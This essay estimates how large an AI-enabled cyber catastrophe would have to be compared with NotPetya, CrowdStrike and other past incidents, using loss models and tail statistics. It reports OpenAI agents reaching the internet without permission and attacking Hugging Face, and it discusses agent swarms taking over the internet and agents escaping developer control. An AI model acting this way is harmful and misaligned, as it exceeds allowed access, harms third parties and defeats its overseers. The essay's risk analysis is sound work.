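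The $6.3 billion theft from Binance in 2026 meets the financial test most easily, because stolen assets are lost property. It is also the only one of these events in which attackers are known to have hijacked an AI tool. But people planned it and prepared for months, so it would probably fail the human oversight condition.

An attack on hospitals may reach the threshold of 50 people more easily than the $1 billion threshold. Serious injuries count as well as deaths, and a large attack might harm that many patients without destroying much property. That harm would be difficult to prove, since researchers have only been able to estimate it statistically across many attacks.

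OpenAI's definition covers more kinds of loss, because "economic damage" can include lost output. But the five main cases and the highest estimate from Eling and his colleagues all fall far below hundreds of billions of dollars. The mildest version of the Lloyd's blackout scenario reaches that level only if the count includes five years of lost output. Its immediate loss of $61 billion falls well short.

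## How far an AI-enabled catastrophe would have to exceed past events

A cyberattack that cost $100 billion would be about eight times as expensive as NotPetya. An attack as widespread as the CrowdStrike outage could reach that total if it also destroyed data and halted two fifths of its victims' work for a month. No past event has combined that reach with such a slow recovery. In September 2026 Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, warned that a swarm of AI agents might do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage within a year, and security experts have argued about the warning since.

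### The main events side by side

The costs below are in 2025 dollars, which adds about 30 per cent to figures from 2017 and 20 per cent to those from 2021.

| Event | Cost | Basis of the figure | Duration | Deaths established | What ended it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MyDoom, 2004 | $73 billion, disputed | mi2g's unpublished method | Mostly hours or days of delayed email | None | Owners cleaned their machines |
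| WannaCry, 2017 | $0.7 billion to $2.6 billion | Range based on the Cambridge estimate | Six hours of free spread, a week or more of disruption in hospitals | None | A researcher triggered the kill switch |
| NotPetya, 2017 | $13 billion | White House assessment, no method given | Ten days to reinstall Maersk's computers, months for the slowest victims | None | Victims rebuilt their systems |
| Colonial Pipeline, 2021 | Up to about $1.2 billion | Rough calculation, mainly of drivers' time | Five and a half days, with shortages for longer | None | Colonial restarted the line |
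| Change Healthcare, 2024 | About $5 billion | UnitedHealth's accounts plus a rough allowance for hospitals and doctors | About a month for most claims, nine months in full | None, but nobody has studied them | UnitedHealth rebuilt the network and customers switched |
| CrowdStrike, 2024 | About $5.5 billion | Parametrix's model of Fortune 500 losses | Hours to days | None, but nobody has studied them | Staff deleted the faulty file |
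| Jaguar Land Rover, 2025 | $2.55 billion | Cyber Monitoring Centre | Five weeks without production | None | JLR restarted its plants in phases |
| Microsoft, 2026 | About $7 billion | Anderson Economic Group | 18 hours of severe disruption, 38 in total | None | Microsoft repaired its servers |

The CrowdStrike and Microsoft outages affected organisations worldwide but were mostly over within days. The stoppages at Change Healthcare and Jaguar Land Rover lasted weeks, but each began with the systems of a single company. NotPetya came closest to being both widespread and prolonged, which helps explain why, if mi2g's figures for the email worms are wrong, it cost the most.

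### From $13 billion to $3.5 trillion

A $100 billion loss would be about 8 times NotPetya's $13 billion but only 1.4 times the disputed figure for MyDoom. If "hundreds of billions" means at least $200 billion, the loss would be at least 15 times NotPetya's and 2.7 times MyDoom's. If the forecast counts only organisations whose own systems fail, the right comparison is NotPetya's direct loss, about $4 billion to $6.5 billion in 2025 dollars, and a direct loss of $100 billion would be 15 to 25 times as large.

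Lloyd's estimated that an attack on a payments system would cost $3.5 trillion in lost output over five years, about 270 times the cost of NotPetya. But most of NotPetya's costs arose soon after the attack, so the two figures cover different periods. In Lloyd's blackout scenario, output lost over five years was about four times the immediate loss. If the same ratio applied to the payments scenario, its immediate loss would be around $875 billion, or 67 times the cost of NotPetya.

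The world economy produces about $330 billion a day, so $100 billion is about seven hours of output and $3.5 trillion is more than ten days.

The multipliers for deaths are larger. An event that killed 2,000 people would have 2,000 times the death toll of the Synnovis attack, which was linked to one death, and 50 to 200 times that of the worst hospital attack, which is statistically estimated to have killed perhaps 10 to 40 people. Deaths also need not rise with financial losses, since an attack on one city's hospitals could kill more people than a month-long worldwide email outage.

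### Which parts of the loss can grow

In the loss formula, N × V × s × d × u + R, lost output is the product of the first five terms, and R is the cost of repair. Doubling any three of the five makes lost output eight times larger. A 270-fold increase would require three of them to each grow by a factor of about 6.5.

Most of the terms can't grow that much. The share of work interrupted (s) and the share never made up (u) can't exceed 100 per cent. Maersk lost about a fifth of its business during NotPetya, so a complete stoppage would have been only about five times as bad per day. The CrowdStrike outage disrupted about a quarter of the Fortune 500, so the number of victims (N) in that group could at most quadruple. Duration (d) has no such limit, so very large losses depend mainly on how long recovery takes.

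### An illustrative attack with CrowdStrike's reach

The hypothetical attack wipes the same machines that crashed in the CrowdStrike outage, and recovery takes 30 days instead of two.

| Assumption | Outage as it happened | Hypothetical attack | Grounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Daily output of all affected organisations (N × V) | $10 billion | $10 billion | A guess, equal to 3 per cent of world output |
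| Share of work stopped (s) | 40% | 40% | A guess, between Maersk's 20% and JLR's near-total stoppage |
| Days (d) | 2 | 30 | Change and JLR each took about a month |
| Share never made up (u) | 50% | 70% | A guess that long backlogs are harder to clear |
| Machines to repair | 8.5 million | 8.5 million | Microsoft's count |
| Repair cost per machine | $120 | $2,000 | Maersk's costs beyond lost revenue came to about $2,700 a machine |

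For the real outage, these assumptions give $4 billion of lost output and $1 billion of repairs. The total is close to Parametrix's estimate, but that isn't evidence for the assumptions, which are guesses chosen to produce a total of about $5 billion.

Destroying the data raises the repair bill to $17 billion and the total to $21 billion, even if everyone is working again after two days. If recovery takes ten days, the total is $37 billion, or $45 billion if firms also make up less of the missed work. With the same reduced catch-up, a 30-day recovery brings the total to $101 billion. Lost output is then 21 times higher than in the real outage, with a factor of 15 from the longer duration and a factor of 1.4 from firms making up less of the missed work.

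Other combinations total $100 billion. The next table gives the number of days required, assuming that 40 per cent of work is stopped throughout and that repair costs rise in proportion to reach.

| Reach | Half of missed output never made up | 70% never made up | 90% never made up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half of CrowdStrike's | 92 days | 65 days | 51 days |
| Same as CrowdStrike's | 42 days | 30 days | 23 days |
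| Twice CrowdStrike's | 17 days | 12 days | 9 days |
| Four times CrowdStrike's | 4 days | 3 days | 2 days |

If an attack hit 34 million machines, four times as many as the CrowdStrike outage, rebuilding them at $2,000 each would cost $68 billion, and a short interruption would cause the remaining losses needed to reach a catastrophe. This result depends heavily on the repair cost. If 70 per cent of missed output is never made up, the attack would need to last 3 days at $2,000 a machine, but 9 days at $120.

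The share of work an attack stops matters just as much. An attack with the reach of the CrowdStrike outage, and with 70 per cent of missed output never made up, would take 59 days to cause $100 billion in losses if victims lost a fifth of their work, as Maersk did, and 12 days if they lost all of it.

These figures leave out losses among customers and suppliers whose own computers still work. In the Cyber Monitoring Centre's estimate for JLR, other organisations bore a little less than half the losses. If customers and suppliers here lost as much as the direct victims, 12 days would be enough instead of 30.

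No plausible change to the assumptions produces a loss of $3.5 trillion. Even if the affected organisations stopped work completely and never made up the lost work, they would lose $10 billion a day, and the losses would take almost a year to reach that total. A loss of trillions would require the failure of something that nearly all production depends on, such as electricity or payments.

### Why simple multiplication can mislead

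The example treats the 30th day as no worse than the first, but daily losses can rise as stocks run out. The East Coast's stored fuel covered much of the Colonial shutdown but could not have done so for long. The factors also affect each other. An airline passenger can switch to a competitor if one carrier fails, but not if they all do. After NotPetya, only customers with few alternative suppliers had a measurable loss.

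A broader attack could also take longer to repair. Suppose the world has enough specialists to help 500 companies at a time, and each company needs ten days. Recovery would take ten days after an attack on 500 companies, but 100 days after an attack on 5,000, with companies disrupted for 55 days on average. Increasing the number of victims tenfold would therefore increase the total days of disruption 55-fold.

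Other effects make multiplication overstate the loss. Companies usually restore their most valuable systems first, and employees find ways to work by hand. If the stopped share in the 30-day example falls steadily from 40 per cent to zero, the total drops from $101 billion to $59 billion. If recovery follows the curve that disaster economists often use, fast at first and slow at the end, the total is $35 billion. All three are 30-day recoveries, so a forecast that gives only a duration leaves the loss uncertain by a factor of about three.

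Manual workarounds can't expand or continue indefinitely. After the attack on Change Healthcare, pharmacies could hand out medicines on trust for a few days, but probably not for months. Estimating the cost of a long attack by multiplying up from a short one tends to overstate it when victims can switch suppliers or improvise, and to understate it when they all depend on one scarce resource.

### Why the largest loss so far is not a limit

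Cyber losses are heavy-tailed, which means that a few events are enormously larger than the rest and the next record may far exceed the last. The costliest event so far is therefore not good evidence of a limit. It would be if losses were distributed like human heights, since nobody will ever be ten times as tall as the tallest person on record.

The usual model is a power law. Above some minimum size m, the probability that a loss exceeds x is (m/x)^a, where a is the tail index. If an event exceeds the record r, the probability that it also exceeds 10r is (m/10r)^a divided by (m/r)^a, which is 10^−a. The record cancels out, so this probability is the same whether the record is $13 billion or $73 billion.

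| Tail index | At least 8 times the record | At least 10 times | At least 270 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 23% | 20% | 2% |
| 1 | 13% | 10% | 0.4% |
| 1.5 | 4% | 3% | 0.02% |

These probabilities apply only to an event that has already broken the record, and most events don't. If events are independent and their sizes follow a stable pattern, the next event is as likely to be the largest as any of the 24 on Johansmeyer's list, so it has a 1 in 25, or 4 per cent, chance of setting a record. If NotPetya is the true record and events continue at the list's rate of about nine a decade, the chance of one at least ten times NotPetya's size within ten years is roughly 9 × 4 per cent × 10^−a, where a is the tail index. This gives about 7 per cent for a tail index of 0.7, just under 4 per cent for 1 and 1 per cent for 1.5.

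This is a rough baseline for a world where nothing has changed. The true chance is lower if severity has fallen since the early worms, as Johansmeyer believes, and higher if AI has made attackers more capable.

### What the tail index might be

*The Nature of Losses from Cyber-Related Events* (Shevchenko, Jang and colleagues, 2022) covers 132,126 incidents from 2008 to 2020, drawn from a commercial database. Only 4,667 had a recorded loss. The median loss was $108,000 and the mean was $16.8 million, about 160 times the median. The costliest 0.5 per cent of incidents cost about as much as all the others combined.

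In the study, 5 per cent of losses exceeded $10 million, 1.4 per cent exceeded $100 million and 0.17 per cent exceeded $1 billion. The study does not report a tail index, but these percentages imply one of about 0.55 between $10 million and $100 million and about 0.9 between $100 million and $1 billion. The higher index is more relevant to catastrophes, though it is based on only about eight losses above $1 billion.

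A related study of the same database, *Cyber Loss Model Risk Translates to Premium Mispricing and Risk Sensitivity* (2022), does estimate the index for each industry, and most of its results are between 0.1 and 0.5. For finance and insurance, they range from 0.11 to 0.28 depending on the method, excluding one unstable method that gave almost zero. An index of 0.2 would mean that 63 per cent of record-breaking losses were at least ten times the old record, which is hard to believe. The methods probably give such results because they fit one curve to every loss, including very small ones, which makes the curve a poor guide to losses of billions. The smallest loss in the information industry was apparently $1.

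The same study then discounted the largest losses, because many are rounded numbers or legal awards that nobody will pay in full. In finance and in administrative services, the index rose above 1, and the model's implied insurance premiums fell by up to 86 and 93 per cent. Discounting these losses is sensible for an insurer worried about bad data, but it removes the events that matter most for a worst case.

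Other estimates disagree about whether the index is above or below 1. Below 1, the model has no finite average, so the average loss tends to keep rising as more data come in. The review *Infinite-mean models in risk management* (2024) reports cyber estimates of 0.6 to 0.7 from earlier work by Eling and others. *Cyber Risk Frequency, Severity and Insurance Viability* (2021) also found values below 1 across most industries and types of incident. But *Building up Cyber Resilience by Better Grasping Cyber Risk* (Dacorogna, Debbabi and Kratz, 2022) found a finite average loss in complaints to the French gendarmerie. The difference may partly reflect who is in the data, since people who complain to the police probably lose much less than companies in the news. Real losses can't exceed the value of the whole economy, so the curve must bend down at some unknown point below that limit.

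All of these studies measure losses at individual organisations, whereas a catastrophe is the sum of many such losses. A company can't lose much more than it is worth, but the total loss from an event can keep growing as more organisations are hit. Delta's $500 million loss was about a tenth of Parametrix's estimate for the CrowdStrike outage, and Merck's share of NotPetya's cost was similar. The size of such events depends more on how many organisations share a weakness than on how much any one of them can lose.

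The database also contains few disruptions. Of the losses that Shevchenko and colleagues analysed, 1,916 came from unauthorised contact or disclosure of personal information and only 181 from network or website disruption. A separate category for disruptions too widespread to assign to individual organisations has only one recorded loss, of $390,000.

Johansmeyer's list does cover whole events. The Hill estimator, a standard way to calculate a tail index, averages the natural logarithms of the ratios between the largest losses and a cut-off, then divides 1 by the result. Applied to the nine events above NotPetya, with NotPetya as the cut-off, it gives an index of about 1.3. That implies a 5 per cent chance that a record-breaking loss would be at least ten times the previous record. With so few events, the 95 per cent interval for the index runs from about 0.4 to 2.1, which puts the chance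 between 1 and 36 per cent. The estimate also depends on mi2g's doubtful figures. Past losses are therefore weak evidence against a much larger one, but the data are too poor to say how likely it is.

### What AI could change in each factor

AI could increase the number of victims by finding flaws in software that many organisations use. *The AI cyber threat is already here* (Wilson, 2026), a Financial Times article, reports that in August 2026 American researchers used OpenAI and Google models to find flaws in PHP, a programming language behind 70 per cent of websites. The flaws had gone unnoticed for more than a decade. *Anthropic's CEO thinks AI agents could hack the internet* (Sabin, 2026) describes another group of researchers who used AI to help build a worm that could take over accounts on the messaging app WeChat and spread without anyone clicking anything.

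So far there is little sign that ordinary criminals use AI in this way. Wilson reports that Orange Cyberdefense, a French security company, counted 7,500 extortion attacks in the first nine months of 2026, compared with 7,100 in all of 2025 and about 1,500 in 2020. It found that none was an automated attack run by AI. Marcus Hutchins, the researcher who stopped WannaCry, says that criminals mostly use AI to write messages that trick people into giving away their passwords. They have little reason to pay for an unknown flaw when a stolen password works. His explanation fits the attacks on Colonial and Change, which both began with stolen login details.

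The share of work interrupted could rise if AI makes industrial equipment easier to attack. Such attacks used to need rare expertise and long preparation. Stuxnet, the American and Israeli attack on Iran's nuclear programme, took years and required a physical replica of the Iranian machinery. Experts told Wilson that the biggest recent shift in favour of attackers is in attacks on industrial equipment, and *AI is getting better at hacking power and water systems* (Sabin, 2026) reported the same trend in October. Britain's cyber chief expects AI attacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, according to ABC News' *UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure by 2028, official says* (2026). Damage to machinery would also increase d and R, because machinery has to be physically repaired or replaced.

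AI could worsen a cyber disruption most by interfering with recovery, because duration has more room to grow than the other factors. NotPetya's makers released it and let it run, and nobody tried to undo the repairs after the CrowdStrike outage. Software agents that kept breaking back in could force victims to rebuild the same systems several times. The failed attempts to knock out WannaCry's kill switch are a small precedent from before the current generation of AI.

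A persistent attack by AI agents would have a weakness that older attacks lacked. Rob T. Lee of the SANS Institute, which trains security staff, told Sabin that hijacked devices cost an attacker almost nothing to run, while AI agents need a model and computing power. A company that sells access to its model can cut the attacker off. Attackers can avoid this by using downloadable models, and Anthropic has seen some switch to these after its safeguards blocked them. They then have to pay for the computing power themselves, which constrains a small group but probably not a government.

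AI also helps defenders. The same models that find a flaw can write the patch, and Microsoft plans to use agents to diagnose outages faster. If AI cut the 30-day recovery in the example to ten days, the loss would fall from $101 billion to $45 billion. But a patch protects only those who install it. WannaCry spread two months after Microsoft had released a patch, and a hospital can't always restart its equipment the day a patch is released.

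Hurried patching can cause outages. The Cipher Brief's *The National Security Threat Hiding Inside America's Infrastructure* (2026) reports that at least eight American systems failed between 12 and 17 November 2026. Wilson reports that US officials blamed the rush to update software for the Microsoft outage, the halt to flights and a failure on a classified network at the National Security Agency. The public details only partly fit this explanation. The bug that contributed to Microsoft's failure dated from July, and the aviation failure involved old equipment that a flood of network traffic had destabilised. Still, if AI keeps finding flaws faster than organisations can test the fixes, accidents like CrowdStrike's should become more common. They would probably remain short, because the people who cause an accident want to end it.

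AI's overall effect on the largest losses is uncertain. AI has clearly made it faster to find flaws, which affects N, but there is much less evidence about its effect on d. In the example, even an attack with wide reach causes a loss of only a few billion dollars if victims recover within two days.

### The 2026 dispute over an imminent catastrophe

In an essay published on 12 September 2026, Amodei called on AI companies to slow down. He warned that within six to twelve months, a swarm of agents might take over the whole internet with a persistent botnet, a network of hijacked computers, and that the damage could run to "hundreds of billions of dollars". The essay followed an incident that summer in which OpenAI's agents got onto the internet without permission and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Franzen (2026) described the incident in *Anthropic CEO says AI swarm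 could ‘take over the entire Internet’*, and Sabin notes that it happened during a hacking test in which OpenAI had turned off some safeguards.

Taking over a computer doesn't necessarily stop it from working. A botnet's owner usually wants the machines to keep running, and most of the computers that MyDoom hijacked did. Numa Dhamani of the security firm iVerify told Sabin that it would be more useful to ask what "take over" means in practice. The cost of repairs depends on the answer. If agents hijacked 100 million computers and each needed a full rebuild at $2,000, repairs alone would cost $200 billion, compared with $2 billion if an automatic update could remove the intruder for $20 a machine. Amodei gave few details about how the attack would unfold, so it isn't clear which case is closer to what he meant.

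Other people in the industry share his worry. In October, Curi reported in *AI companies plot "day after" scenarios for public revolt* (Axios, 2026) that executives at Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies were privately planning for the public anger that would follow an AI catastrophe. They thought the most likely cause was a cyberattack that cut off banking, the internet, or even power and water. Many insiders expected a major event within six to twelve months. OpenAI said its exercises do not treat such scenarios as inevitable, and Anthropic declined to comment.

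*Behind the Curtain — AI 2027* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes the hedge fund Bridgewater as saying that it manages money on the basis of a "one-in-three chance of an economically destabilizing attack within the next year". In the baseline calculation, the chance of any new record in a given year is under 4 per cent, and even NotPetya did not destabilise the world economy. Bridgewater's estimate is therefore at least nine times the historical rate. It makes sense only if AI has already changed the odds a great deal, or if Bridgewater means something much milder by "destabilizing" than the word suggests.

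In *The Day After 2*, Sean Lawson (2026), who writes about cybersecurity policy, traces such exercises to *The Day After*, a 1983 television film about nuclear war, and to cyber war games that the research institute RAND ran in the 1990s. In one RAND scenario, published in 1996, Iran launched devastating cyberattacks on its neighbours and the United States. Thirty years later the United States is at war with Iran, and Lawson says cyberattacks have been the least effective of Iran's responses. He argues that the companies' scenarios are marketing aimed at Congress, though he agrees that planning for emergencies is worthwhile.

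Thirty years of failed predictions are a good reason to distrust confident dates, but they are weaker evidence about whether a disaster is possible, since the earlier forecasters were not describing software that can find flaws by itself. The marketing explanation is also incomplete. Amodei committed Anthropic to the first step of his slowdown plan whether or not its rivals followed, which could cost the company money. The commitment could also lead to rules that favor a leading company, so motive doesn't settle the question.

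Robert Lee, chief executive of the security firm Dragos, takes a position between the two. (The argument about computing costs came from his near-namesake at SANS.) He told Wilson that the threat is less bad than people like to imagine but "worse than most people realise". He thinks talk of theoretical worst cases distracts from the criminals and governments that already use AI. He believes defenders could win but does not expect them to. Lee's warning is compatible with the loss record. Many more attacks costing $50 million each would do serious harm without producing a $100 billion event, since it would take 2,000 of them to add up to that amount.

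### Luck, restraint and recovery

The best argument for expecting something much worse is that no past event fully tested what an attacker could do. Luck cut WannaCry short and helped Maersk recover. Attackers' goals may also have limited losses more than their abilities did, since ransomware gangs want their victims to survive and pay, and NotPetya's makers seem to have aimed at one country. Hutchins suspects that the most capable governments are stockpiling unknown flaws, and points out that outsiders see only the ones they use.

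James Lewis accepted much of this in 2020 but drew the opposite conclusion. In *Dismissing Cyber Catastrophe*, written for the Washington research institute CSIS, he argued that governments hold back because they fear retaliation, and that criminals have neither the skill nor a reason to cause mass destruction. His claim that nobody had ever died from a cyberattack is now out of date, but his point about restraint still applies to governments. AI weakens his point about criminals' skill, and fear of retaliation would not restrain an AI agent that had escaped its developer's control.

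The strongest counterargument is that people have recovered every time. Lewis compares this with the bombing of cities in the Second World War, when planners expected production to collapse but factories resumed work. *Putting the Cyber Threat in Perspective* (Johansmeyer, 2025) treats the ability to undo the damage as a natural limit on cyber losses. Johansmeyer's *State-Actor Cyber Catastrophes* puts the cost of catastrophes caused by governments at $40 billion over 26 years, less than half of the $100 billion loss in the example.

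The recoveries are stronger evidence than they may seem, because very different victims recovered in different ways and did not all depend on one lucky accident. Luck reduced the damage in some of these events and increased it in others, such as the Change Healthcare attack, where the attackers got in through one poorly protected server.

But in all of these cases, either the attack had stopped by the time most of the repair work began or there had never been an attack. The record is therefore good evidence that companies can rebuild within weeks when no one is attacking them, but it offers almost no evidence about thousands of companies trying to rebuild while capable attackers keep breaking in, or while they all wait for the same scarce equipment. A forecast of $100 billion or more is credible to the extent that it explains how one of those two things would happen.
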